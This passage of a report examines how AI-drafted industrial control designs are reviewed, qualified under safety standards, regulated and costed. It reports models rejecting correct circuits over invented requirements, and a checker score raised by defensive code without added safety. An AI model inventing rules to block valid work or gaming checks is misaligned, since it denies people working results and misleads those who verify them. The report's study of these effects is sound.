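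Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, argues for making the specification the controlling document, with automated checks as the work moves through specifying, planning, implementing and validating. In "vibe coding", by contrast, people accept a generated program mostly because it seems to work. Under Alenezi's approach, an engineer who wants a different level limit changes the narrative and regenerates the diagram, so the two stay consistent. However, the new diagram may also differ in places that nobody meant to change, so someone still has to compare it with the old one.

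AI reviewers also catch more faults when the rules are written down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on faults that break industry conventions, such as an aircraft maintenance rule that waits for both a flight-hour limit and a flight-cycle limit when reaching either should trigger maintenance. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. Stating the convention in the specification raised the low detection rates to match the high ones.

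*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) states that human inspection has long found wrong boundaries and assumptions, while tests find wrong outputs. It adds that a team able to review 200 lines a day in depth can't review an agent's 2,000 lines a day as thoroughly.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving an AND function because the tool labelled it "interlock", and an error of omission by overlooking a missing level switch because the tool gave no warning.

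*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a classic 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when automation was present.

Expertise doesn't fully protect designers from relying too much on a model. In a small study of gear design, *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), one experienced designer took the model's top suggestion. When the model rated every placement as equally likely, he became frustrated instead of using his own judgement.

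### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the people who supervise it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises her reasoning. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the hardest cases, which require skills they used to maintain through that routine work. People also spend their time monitoring a system that rarely fails, a task they do badly.

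An engineer who has drawn 50 level interlocks has probably seen a stuck transmitter and will check for that case. If a tool draws the next 500, that engineer's memory of the problem fades, and a new colleague may never gain that experience. The company then depends on both of them to notice the one diagram the tool got wrong.

Good evidence from other fields supports parts of this argument. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which generative AI improved high-school students' results during practice but lowered their exam scores once they lost access. These students failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) cites airline pilots as an example of skill loss. Their manual flying deteriorated even though they had far more training than a short course could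 provide. Neither group closely resembles control engineers, and it is unclear how much practice an engineer needs to stay a good reviewer.

### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people oversee a coding agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's program passed the supplied checks but violated a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

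Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. Most of them did check the code:

| How far participants got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired the other two defects by less targeted checking or by reading and editing the code. One billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it by leaving a nonzero balance. Similarly, running the reactor program at 50% and 95% does not show what happens when LT-104 fails.

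Confidence was a poor indicator of whether participants had dealt with the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of that difference is presumably the time needed for the repair. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but those groups had only six and seven people.

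The rate also depended on the defect, ranging from 8% for one task to 75% for another, so 39% is not a general measure of human review. The study shows that people miss plausible errors in generated code. It included no human-written code for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they would catch more of these errors in a colleague's code.

### Judging a formal property

With proof, reviewers focus less on the program and more on the property it must satisfy. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can judge statements of such properties. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a generated assertion about what the function must return. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally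 confident in both cases.

Suppose 10% of a tool's assertions are wrong and reviewers perform at these rates. The share of wrong assertions among those they accept is then

$$\frac{0.10\times0.51}{0.10\times0.51+0.90\times0.74}\approx7\%.$$

The review has removed barely a third of the problem, and it has also rejected about a quarter of the correct assertions.

The assertions were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older models. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the experiment measured how well people spot mistakes, and rarer mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot. The participants also couldn't run the code. The two versions of the reactor's level property differ only when the reading is "not a number". That difference would be hard to spot by eye, but a single test with an invalid reading would reveal it.

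Other ways of helping the reviewer have had mixed results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones, and saved no time. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help with understanding code increased measured workload regardless of the code's size, because people had to manage the assistant and check its answers as well as read the code.

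### Thirty experts against GPT-4o

*Predictive Prototyping* (Yong and Camburn, 2026) compared how well people and GPT-4o judge designs. Thirty design and engineering professionals, with an average of 5.2 years' experience, saw a picture and a description of each of 12 designs that had already been built. They estimated what each had cost and how well it had performed. GPT-4o answered the same questions 30 times, both on its own and with a database of more than 20,000 projects from the do-it-yourself website Instructables.

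| Who made the estimate | Error in cost | Error in performance |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 194% | 385% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 109% |
| GPT-4o with the database | 20% | 33% |
| Thirty experts combined | 85% | 211% |
| GPT-4o, 30 answers combined | 45% | 86% |
| GPT-4o with the database, 30 answers combined | 12% | 22% |

The model did much better, even without the database. Combining answers seems to help everyone, but Yong and Camburn used root-mean-square error for single answers and mean absolute error for combined ones. The first measure is never smaller than the second on the same data, so some of the apparent gain comes from the change of measure.

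The experts' errors are weaker evidence against human reviewers than they seem. Some experts mistook a $43 model rocket for a real space rocket, and root-mean-square error gives large mistakes extra weight. The experts also had no price database, although an engineer at work would look prices up. The 12 designs came from public repositories and research papers, so some of the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

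The experts predicted usability problems better than the model, scoring 81.2 against 72.2 for similarity to the documented issues. That score compares keywords, so it is weak evidence of quality, as similarity to expert text was in the hazard analyses.

Yong and Camburn also built one of the model's suggestions, a hairdryer nozzle with internal vanes. It improved average airflow by 10%, within the predicted 10–15%, but reduced noise by only 3%, short of the predicted 6–12%. The study is good evidence that a model can give a quick first estimate for familiar kinds of product. But most of the designs were consumer, hobby or research items, and estimating a price is a very different task from noticing that an interlock has no backup.

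### Models that reject too much

Finding faults in circuits is closer to a design review. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models a specification and one circuit at a time, without letting them simulate it. The set contained 114 pairs, each with one correct and one faulty circuit, and most of the faults were real mistakes by code-generating models. Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits, but models rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 was among the best, accepting 3.5% of the faulty circuits and rejecting 1.8% of the correct ones.

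Most of these models rejected too much, whereas the programmers in the two experiments tended to accept too much. The figures don't show that models are better reviewers, because the tasks were different and nobody gave engineers the same circuits. They suggest that a strong model is useful for a first review of a small circuit with a clear specification. Mahmud found that wrongful rejections often came from invented requirements, for example about reset style, so when a model rejects a circuit, the engineer should ask which sentence of the specification the circuit violates.

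Models also gave more accurate verdicts when they had to write their reasons first, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. Asking the model to trace the logic after its verdict didn't help.

### One agent supervising another

Supervision can also mean guiding work in progress. In *Supervising Ralph Wiggum*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2026) had agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro design a 400-volt battery pack with as much capacity as possible. The pack had to fit in a box of 1,000 by 1,000 by 250 millimetres, deliver 48 amperes and stay at or below 60 °C. After each attempt, ordinary software calculated the temperature and capacity and checked the limits.

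In the plain version, the agent simply tried again until it was satisfied. In the second version, it also had to assess its own progress and identify what was holding the design back. In the third, a separate agent did that assessment and suggested a strategy. Each version ran 30 times:

| Version | Mean capacity (Ah) | Median (Ah) | Mean number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 72 | 62.5 | 9.1 |
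| Self-monitoring | 106 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Separate supervisor | 141 | 160 | 9.4 |

The better designs used more parallel strings of cells, which reduces the heat each cell produces. A cell with resistance $R$ carrying current $I$ produces heat $Q=I^2R$. With 20 parallel strings, each cell carries 2.4 amperes and, at 0.05 ohms, produces 0.29 watts. With 40 strings, each carries 1.2 amperes and produces 0.07 watts. Doubling the number of strings also doubles the capacity. The plain agent more often left wider gaps between the cells, which also cools them but uses up space. The supervised agent was more likely to abandon that approach.

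This is a large gain for one extra agent, although the count of attempts excludes the supervisor's own model calls. The self-monitoring version produced the best single design, which had a capacity of 192.5 ampere-hours and matched the researchers' own best. The supervised designs averaged about 27% less than that.

The supervisor in this experiment could advise on a design but not reject it, and ordinary software enforced the limits. Nearly every run of all three versions produced a valid pack, so the study provides little evidence about catching errors. Both agents also used the same model, so they could have misunderstood the brief in the same way without noticing. Nobody tested a human supervisor in the same role.

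### Ways to improve a review

Several remedies are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them on engineers:

| Method | What it would mean for the reactor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The reviewer writes down what the valve should do at 10%, 50% and 95% before opening the diagram | One experiment, not on engineers, found less over-reliance |
| Independent calculation | The reviewer works out the safe limit from the feed rate and valve delay | Indirect |
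| Seeded errors | A colleague plants known faults in some diagrams and later reveals them | Indirect |
| Smaller changes | The reviewer sees the interlock separately from the alarm colours | Observational |
| Traceable reasons | Each block refers to a sentence in the narrative | Experiments on explanations found no overall gain |

The best-tested way to reduce over-reliance on AI is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which this and similar interruptions reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. It also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past this step.

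An independent calculation goes further, because it gives the reviewer a result that didn't come from the tool. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who found a defect usually did something similar: they devised a test for a particular requirement. But participants chose whether to devise such tests, and the better programmers may have done so more often.

Seeded errors address a different weakness, which is that people miss more faults when faults are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) traces this pattern through radiology and airport baggage screening. Planting known faults makes faults seem more common. Dissanayake and colleagues provide a hint that this could work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The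 second group had only six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks. If the effect is real, the benefit of an occasional planted fault would wear off quickly.

The choice of planted faults also matters. On the same 42 circuits, the models in Mahmud's study missed 28 of 504 real faults but nine of 504 artificial ones, such as a swapped operator. Faults from past projects would therefore make better practice than an obviously reversed comparison. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before the program reaches the plant.

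Smaller changes help reviewers only up to a point. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that mixing unrelated changes makes faults harder to find. However, *Does Order Matter?* (2026) finds that very small changes can leave reviewers without enough context. A reviewer who sees only a new value for `HighLimit` can't tell whether the valve closes fast enough for that limit.

Kaufman and colleagues found that adding a plain-English comment to an assertion had no overall benefit, even when the comment was accurate. People were less accurate with incomplete comments than with accurate ones, and more confident than with no comment. A reference to the exact sentence in the narrative may work better than a fluent explanation because the reviewer can check it in seconds, but this is untested.

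### The case against rushed review

Human review may add very little if reviewers have no time. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in its GitHub data received no review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026 human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Attention therefore seems to have fallen for both kinds of change.

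Less review hasn't always had visible consequences. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. After accounting for how busy the developers were, it found no clear sign that AI-written changes needed more follow-up repairs than other changes. If that is typical, a hurried approval mainly delays the work and gives everyone else a false sense of security. *A Tool-Invariant Framework* addresses the related objection that AI will soon be so reliable that checking is "theater".

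The argument holds for hurried approvals. If a reviewer gets five minutes for a diagram that Koziolek and colleagues expect to take about 43, the project shouldn't count the approval as a safeguard. But the company's record is weak evidence for dropping review of a reactor, because its developers could fix a fault the following week and the study covered only 14 days. A reactor's faulty level interlock may do no harm for ten years, until the level first reaches the limit.

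A more reliable tool would still need human review, because some of the reviewer's questions concern facts that the tool never received. If the narrative doesn't mention the second level switch, even a perfect translation will omit it. It makes sense to check the 32 connections in the reactor diagram by automatic comparison, so that the reviewer can spend time on the interlock, the hazard analysis and inspecting the acid valve in person.

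## Who may approve a generated design

Reviewers report to someone with the authority to accept or reject the design. For the reactor, a control engineer at the vendor signs the diagram, and the plant's owner accepts the controller after the factory test. If the owner relies on the interlock for safety, an independent assessor should examine it too. These people can use evidence from AI tools, but a person or an organisation remains responsible for accepting the design.

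The evidence can concern the product, the process that led to it or the tools involved:

| Evidence about | Example for the level interlock | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The valve closes at 95% in the simulated reactor | That it closes in situations nobody tested |
| Process | Records of the hazard analysis and reviews, and of who carried them out | That those people decided correctly |
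| Tool | Test results for the exact version that drew the diagram | That this particular diagram is correct |

The wind foundation's approval in principle was based mainly on calculations about the foundation itself, while approval under software standards depends much more on the process and the tools.

### AI that designs and AI that operates

A neural network that decided in every scan whether to open the acid valve would have to behave safely for as long as the plant ran. A language model that drafts the four-line program is used only before the plant starts, and the controller then runs ordinary code.

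This difference matters for approval. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that DO-178C, the main software standard for aircraft, requires links in both directions between requirements and code. A neural network has no line of code that corresponds to a given requirement, because its behaviour comes from training. In the generated interlock, the line `HighAlarm := Level >= 90.0` corresponds to the narrative's upper limit, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

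The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), separates AI inside a safety-related system (usage level A) from AI that engineers use only to develop one (level B). Level C covers AI that affects the safety function indirectly, such as software that changes how often the safety system has to act. Level D covers AI that is isolated from the safety function.

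The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, no method known when the report came out reduced the risk enough. An assessor who puts a large language model in Class III therefore can't justify trusting the model itself, and has to rely on evidence about its output.

### When a tool needs qualification

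Tool qualification is evidence that a project can rely on a tool for a given use. A tool generally needs to be qualified if it could introduce or miss an error that no later step would catch.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial safety systems, and process plants normally follow IEC 61511, the version for their sector. IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes (EL-Sayed, 2024, *IEC 61508*). T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the running program. T2 tools, such as static analysers, can miss a fault but can't create one. T1 tools, such as text editors, don't contribute output to the running program or check it for faults.

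A T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and each new version needs qualifying again. A compiler's documentation defines what each instruction should do, but no comparable document defines which diagram a language model should draw for a given narrative, so there is little to check the model against. A long record of successful use also counts as evidence, but a model can't accumulate one if its developer replaces it after a few months.

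The standard lists requirements tools that don't generate code under T1, so they need no qualification. EL-Sayed criticises this because errors in such tools can still affect safety. The exemption is a more serious problem for a language model than for a text editor. If a model writes "95%" instead of "90%" in the control narrative, every later step can implement the wrong limit. HSE found that inadequate specifications were the most common primary cause of the incidents it studied.

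The car standard ISO 26262 sets a tool confidence level from two ratings, tool impact and error detection. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* defines tool impact as the possibility that a malfunction introduces an error or fails to detect one, and error detection as the confidence that other measures would prevent or catch it. A tool at the lowest level, TCL1, needs no qualification. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* points out that the project must then check everything the tool produces, so TCL1 doesn't show that the tool is reliable. It adds that this checking can cost more than qualifying the tool. Validas sells qualification services, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible for a large program.

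Aviation has the most detailed scheme, DO-330. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The most demanding level has 76 objectives. It applies, for example, to a tool that turns diagrams into source code for the most critical aircraft software when nobody reviews that code against the diagrams. The lowest level has 14 objectives and requires no evidence from the tool's developer about how it was built. Compilers usually need no qualification because the project tests the compiled program.

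The reactor is neither a car nor an aircraft, but applying all three standards to it shows how they differ:

| Standard | Model that drafts the program | Model that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | T3 | T2 |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1 if later checks would very probably catch its errors, otherwise TCL2 or TCL3 | The same rule |
| DO-330, if nobody verifies the output | One of the four highest levels, depending on how critical the software is | One of the two lowest levels |

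The next edition of IEC 61508 will probably bring it closer to the car industry's approach. EL-Sayed's slides show a 2024 draft with four levels of tool confidence. These are the levels for a function rated 3 out of 4 for its impact on safety:

| Type of tool | Errors show up in the tool's own input or output | Errors show up in later data | No such detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generates part of the safety function | 1 | 2 | 3 |
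| Looks for errors in it | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At level 1, the draft highly recommends only user documentation and a plan for using the tool, both of which a company could write for a language model. At level 3, it also highly recommends a specification of the tool and evidence from its development. Few users of a commercial language model could obtain these, so whether a company can use the model at all may depend on good checks of its output.

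### Approving the reactor program

Suppose a language model drafts the interlock. A model checker, which is ordinary software, then proves that acid flows only between the limits, and an engineer tests the program on the simulated reactor. Under DO-330's logic, the language model needs no qualification because the model checker and the engineer verify its output independently. The project depends on the model checker, which is easier to qualify because it has a defined task.

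Suppose a second language model replaces the engineer's review and reports "no faults found", so the project proceeds. An engineer can check a program for mistakes, but can't tell from that report what the model overlooked. The Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that independent verification of a checking tool must confirm the activity that the tool replaced. In practice, someone has to repeat the review, which removes most of the saving.

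This helps explain why Validas puts tools that verify AI systems in TCL3, although DO-330 reserves its highest levels for tools that can insert errors. A faulty program still has to pass the checker, but a fault that the checker misses may go straight into the plant, so the stricter treatment seems right when the checker is the last safeguard.

The second model may also share the first one's mistakes. *Generation and Verification* (2026), a study of car software at the supplier AUMOVIO, describes an AI assistant whose checker was kept independent of the generator for this reason. Even then, the study found that adding defensive code everywhere raised the program's score without making the program safer. A sensible rule for the reactor would let the drafting model help find faults but would not count its approval.

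A human check can provide just as little assurance. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people supervising a coding agent repaired only 39% of the hidden defects. A reviewer's signature alone therefore shouldn't count as independent verification, and the approver needs to know what the reviewer tested.

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025), written by a co-founder of Validas, proposes far fewer human steps. In this mainly theoretical proposal, AI tools design the architecture, write code and tests, and carry out reviews, while conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage validate the results. Such checks could reveal that no test runs the high-level alarm, but not that the reactor needs a second level switch.

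*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how observable the result is. Observability is a useful addition to the standards' criteria, because omissions are harder to see than wrong connections.

### Different runs and new versions

The same prompt can produce different programs, so Mahmud and colleagues had each model write three solutions to every problem. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a model checker and the tools built around it, attributes the variation to random sampling, the way servers group requests, and unannounced model updates. The survey calls this variation a fundamental obstacle to certification, because IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178C assume that a verification tool gives the same output for the same input.

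The obstacle is smaller for a drafting model. Once the model has written the interlock, the company can store that exact text, check it and install it. Another run would have produced a different program, but that doesn't matter as long as nobody regenerates the file after the checks.

For a checking model, variation can undermine the result. Suppose a model wrongly accepts a faulty program in 10% of runs, independently each time. If a hurried team repeats the check until it passes, the chance of acceptance within five runs is

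$$1-0.9^5\approx41\%.$$

The team should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and investigate every rejection.

Repeatability also doesn't guarantee correctness. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a method that extracts formal models from AI-generated Java programs, with a script that confirms that repeated extractions produce byte-identical files. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that a model has the same meaning as its source program. For example, a tool that always turned the interlock's OR into AND would produce the same wrong model every time.

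Traceability means that someone can later reconstruct how the design came about. *Generation and Verification* recommends logging the prompts, the context, the model's identity and the reports of the analysis tools. For the reactor, the log should also contain the version of the narrative, the unedited output, every later change with the name of the person who made it, and the test results for the final program. It has to identify the exact version of the model, because a product name such as "GPT-5" may refer to different models over time. The supplier may withdraw that version long before the reactor closes, so the log has to be understandable without rerunning the model.

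### Principles from Mälardalen University

Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, ask whether established certification principles can survive generative AI. The team, led from Mälardalen University in Sweden, identifies three:

- *Human responsibility:* a responsible person stands behind every engineering decision.
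- *Independent eyes:* experts who did not take part in the design verify it.
- *Human-first:* designers consider ethical, legal and social concerns as well as technical quality.

The paper starts from the premise that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents for safety-critical systems. It proposes treating each automated step as a possible loss of control unless someone can formally justify its correctness. Taken literally, this rule is very strict, because engineers already rely on compilers and drawing software without a formal proof and test the results instead. The rule makes more sense for steps where an error, such as leaving a hazard out of the analysis, would be hard to notice later.

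Bucaioni and colleagues also want assurance to become an interactive activity during development instead of a check at the end. That would find problems earlier, but it conflicts with independent assessment, because an assessor who spends months helping to steer the drafting model becomes one of the designers. A project could solve this by involving one expert throughout and keeping another out until the final assessment. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment, so its principles are best read as well-argued proposals.

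### Where regulators stand

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This position closely follows DO-330, which EASA already recognises. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

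Most of EASA's detailed work on AI concerns systems that operate in aviation. Its first proposed rules, from November 2025, cover machine learning from data and leave generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The related industry standard, ED-324, was due by the end of 2026.

Nuclear regulators have also focused on AI inside the plant. In September 2024, the regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint considerations for AI in nuclear applications, under which the care needed depends on how autonomous the AI is and the consequences of its failure. A model that drafts a program for an engineer to check would have little autonomy, but its failure could have serious consequences.

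Industrial control depends more on international standards than on rules from a single regulator. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still current. Voting on the software part of its successor closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, and the new text has an annex on support tools. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The general part will contain more detailed requirements for competence and for the independence of safety assessors.

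The planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is the most relevant to generated designs because it will cover AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions. ELISA (2026), a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical software, reports that the draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until that guidance is final, each company has to persuade its assessor that the older rules fit.

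### EU laws and their dates

European product laws mostly apply to what a company sells or operates, whether a person or an AI designed it. The EU AI Act sets strict requirements for AI used as a safety component in running certain critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. A model that only drafted a program is not a safety component of the plant, and fixed logic such as the four-line interlock is probably not an AI system under the Act.

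Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure by 16 months, according to the National Law Review. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the supporting standards, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

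| Law | Relevance to a generated design | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, as amended | Applies if high-risk AI runs in the plant or inside a product; usually not to the drafting tool | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, including PLCs, must assess security risks, prevent unauthorised access and handle vulnerabilities | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; most others from 11 December 2027 |
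| Machinery Regulation | Control systems must withstand foreseeable malicious interference, and machines must keep a log of safety software versions | 20 January 2027 |

The Machinery Regulation would cover a motor-driven stirrer in the reactor, for example, but not the vessel itself. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a PLC maker is responsible for an unprotected setting even if an AI model wrote the firmware.

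### The signature and the damages

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign documents outside their competence or "not prepared under their direction and control". For the interlock, this plausibly means that the engineer set the task, can explain why the diagram uses OR rather than AND, and had the time and authority to change it. An engineer who pastes in the narrative and signs the result after five minutes would struggle to meet that standard. In many US states, engineers who design products for their own employer don't need a licence, so an engineer at an automation vendor may answer to the company rather than a licensing board.

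EL-Sayed notes that the developers who use a tool are also responsible for qualifying it, though its vendor can help by supplying documents and test results.

If the program contains the AND error and an overflow injures someone, several parties may be liable. The plant's owner is responsible for operating the reactor safely. The automation vendor supplied the faulty controller, and the contractor may have written an ambiguous narrative. In a negligence case, a court would normally consider whether each took reasonable care. Using a model doesn't remove the duty to take that care. Records of the prompts, tests and approvals could help either side.

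The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A claim against the vendor for the faulty controller would therefore be fairly straightforward in principle. A claim against the AI company is less certain, because its model helped write the program but is not part of the controller. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, so the owner would have to recover the cost of the reactor through contracts or insurance. Contracts for AI services often limit the supplier's liability, which could leave the vendor with most of the loss.

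### Whether to judge only the product

There is a good argument for judging only the finished program and ignoring the tool and process that produced it. The same code behaves the same way whether an engineer, a compiler or a language model wrote it, and nobody requires a qualification file for an engineer's thinking. Language models also change so often that a long qualification may be out of date by the time it ends, while a proof about the finished program remains valid. Rules about the product alone would also let a small company with a new tool compete on equal terms.

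Aviation already accepts much of this for tools that generate code, which don't need to be qualified if their output is independently verified. The argument fails when the evidence about the product is too weak to stand alone. EL-Sayed calculates that software must run for about 3 million hours, or 342 years, without failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails at most once in a million hours. The slides associate that target with the lowest safety integrity level. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) gives a limit of one failure in a billion hours for flight control. By the same calculation, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have to fly for about 1,000 years without a failure to show that it meets this limit.

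A formal proof avoids the wait, but the approver then has to trust the proof checker and the property. The approver can't tell from the product alone whether an independent engineer wrote that property or the drafting model derived it from its own misreading; that takes evidence about the process.

*Bounding the Black Box* also reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record resulted from a failure of software certified under DO-178. This record is impressive support for process rules, but it depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The software behaved as specified, so it would have passed a test against that specification. The fault lay in earlier decisions about how much to trust a single sensor, and the reactor's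 designers face the same decision with LT-104.

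## What generated designs save and what they cost

The tests, reviews and records that an approver relies on take engineers' time, and a generated design needs them just as much as a hand-drawn one. A tool that cuts drawing time by 95% therefore cuts the total cost by less, sometimes by much less. For one design, such as the diagram for the reactor section, the whole-life cost is roughly

$$C=\frac{S}{N}+G+K+R+W+M+pL.$$

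| Term | Meaning | Example for the reactor diagram |
|---|---|---|
| $S/N$ | Set-up cost, spread over the $N$ designs that share it | Adapting the prompts to a vendor's block library |
| $G$ | Generation | Model fees, or an engineer's hours spent drawing |
| $K$ | Checking | Simulations and the factory acceptance test |
| $R$ | Review | An engineer compares the diagram with the narrative |
| $W$ | Rework | Correcting what the checks and the review find |
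| $M$ | Maintenance | Later changes, and the checks they require |
| $pL$ | Expected loss from failure: its probability times its cost | A wrong interlock lets the reactor overflow |

The same formula applies to human-led design, with different values. It leaves out build cost because both diagrams would run on the same controller. It would need a build-cost term for a structure such as the floating wind foundation, which had reported savings of 8.1% in steel and capital.

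### Spec2Control's labour saving

The 94–96% saving that Koziolek and colleagues report for Spec2Control covers only part of this sum. They estimated the review time by allowing a set time for each element of a diagram, such as one minute per connection. This gave 19.4 to 114.7 minutes per section, with the median of 42.8. They then assumed that drawing a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long as reviewing it, or 85.6 to 128.4 minutes. For a generated diagram they counted five minutes of rework and no labour for generation, since the tests ran unattended:

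$$1-\frac{5}{85.6}=94.2\%,\qquad 1-\frac{5}{128.4}=96.1\%.$$

Koziolek and colleagues left out the review because a diagram needs one whoever draws it. That is a reasonable way to measure drawing, but a project pays for both. With 42.8 minutes of review on each side, the saving becomes

$$1-\frac{5+42.8}{85.6+42.8}=62.8\%,\qquad 1-\frac{5+42.8}{128.4+42.8}=72.1\%.$$

The tool saves 80.6 to 123.4 minutes per section in both calculations. Only the total has changed.

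The 63% to 72% range depends on the assumed factor of two to three. The team's other estimate, one to two hours of manual work for a section like the reactor's, would give 54% to 71%. Reviewing a generated diagram may also take longer, because no colleague can explain why a block is there. If it took twice as long, the saving would fall to between 29% and 47%.

Model fees hardly matter. One section used about 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, of input and 60,000 of output. At GPT-5's prices of $1.25 and $10 per million tokens, that comes to

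$$0.025\times1.25+0.060\times10\approx\$0.63,$$

which would pay an engineer on $100 an hour for 23 seconds.

Setting up the tool costs more. On commercial projects, Koziolek and colleagues found that each block library needs its own prompt workflow, and that someone must interview experienced engineers to learn how they combine the blocks. If this takes 200 hours at $100 an hour, set-up costs $20,000. At the same hourly rate, the tool saves about $134 to $206 per section, so recovering the cost takes roughly 100 to 150 sections. The ten plants in the dataset have only 65 sections in total. But a mid-sized plant can occupy ten control engineers for more than a year, so a vendor that reuses its library across projects should recover the money quickly.

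### Work that faster generation leaves unchanged

In Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, a standard formula from computing shows how little a faster generator may change the whole job. If generation takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

With $f=0.2$ and $s=20$, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times faster. Even instant generation would give no more than 1.25.

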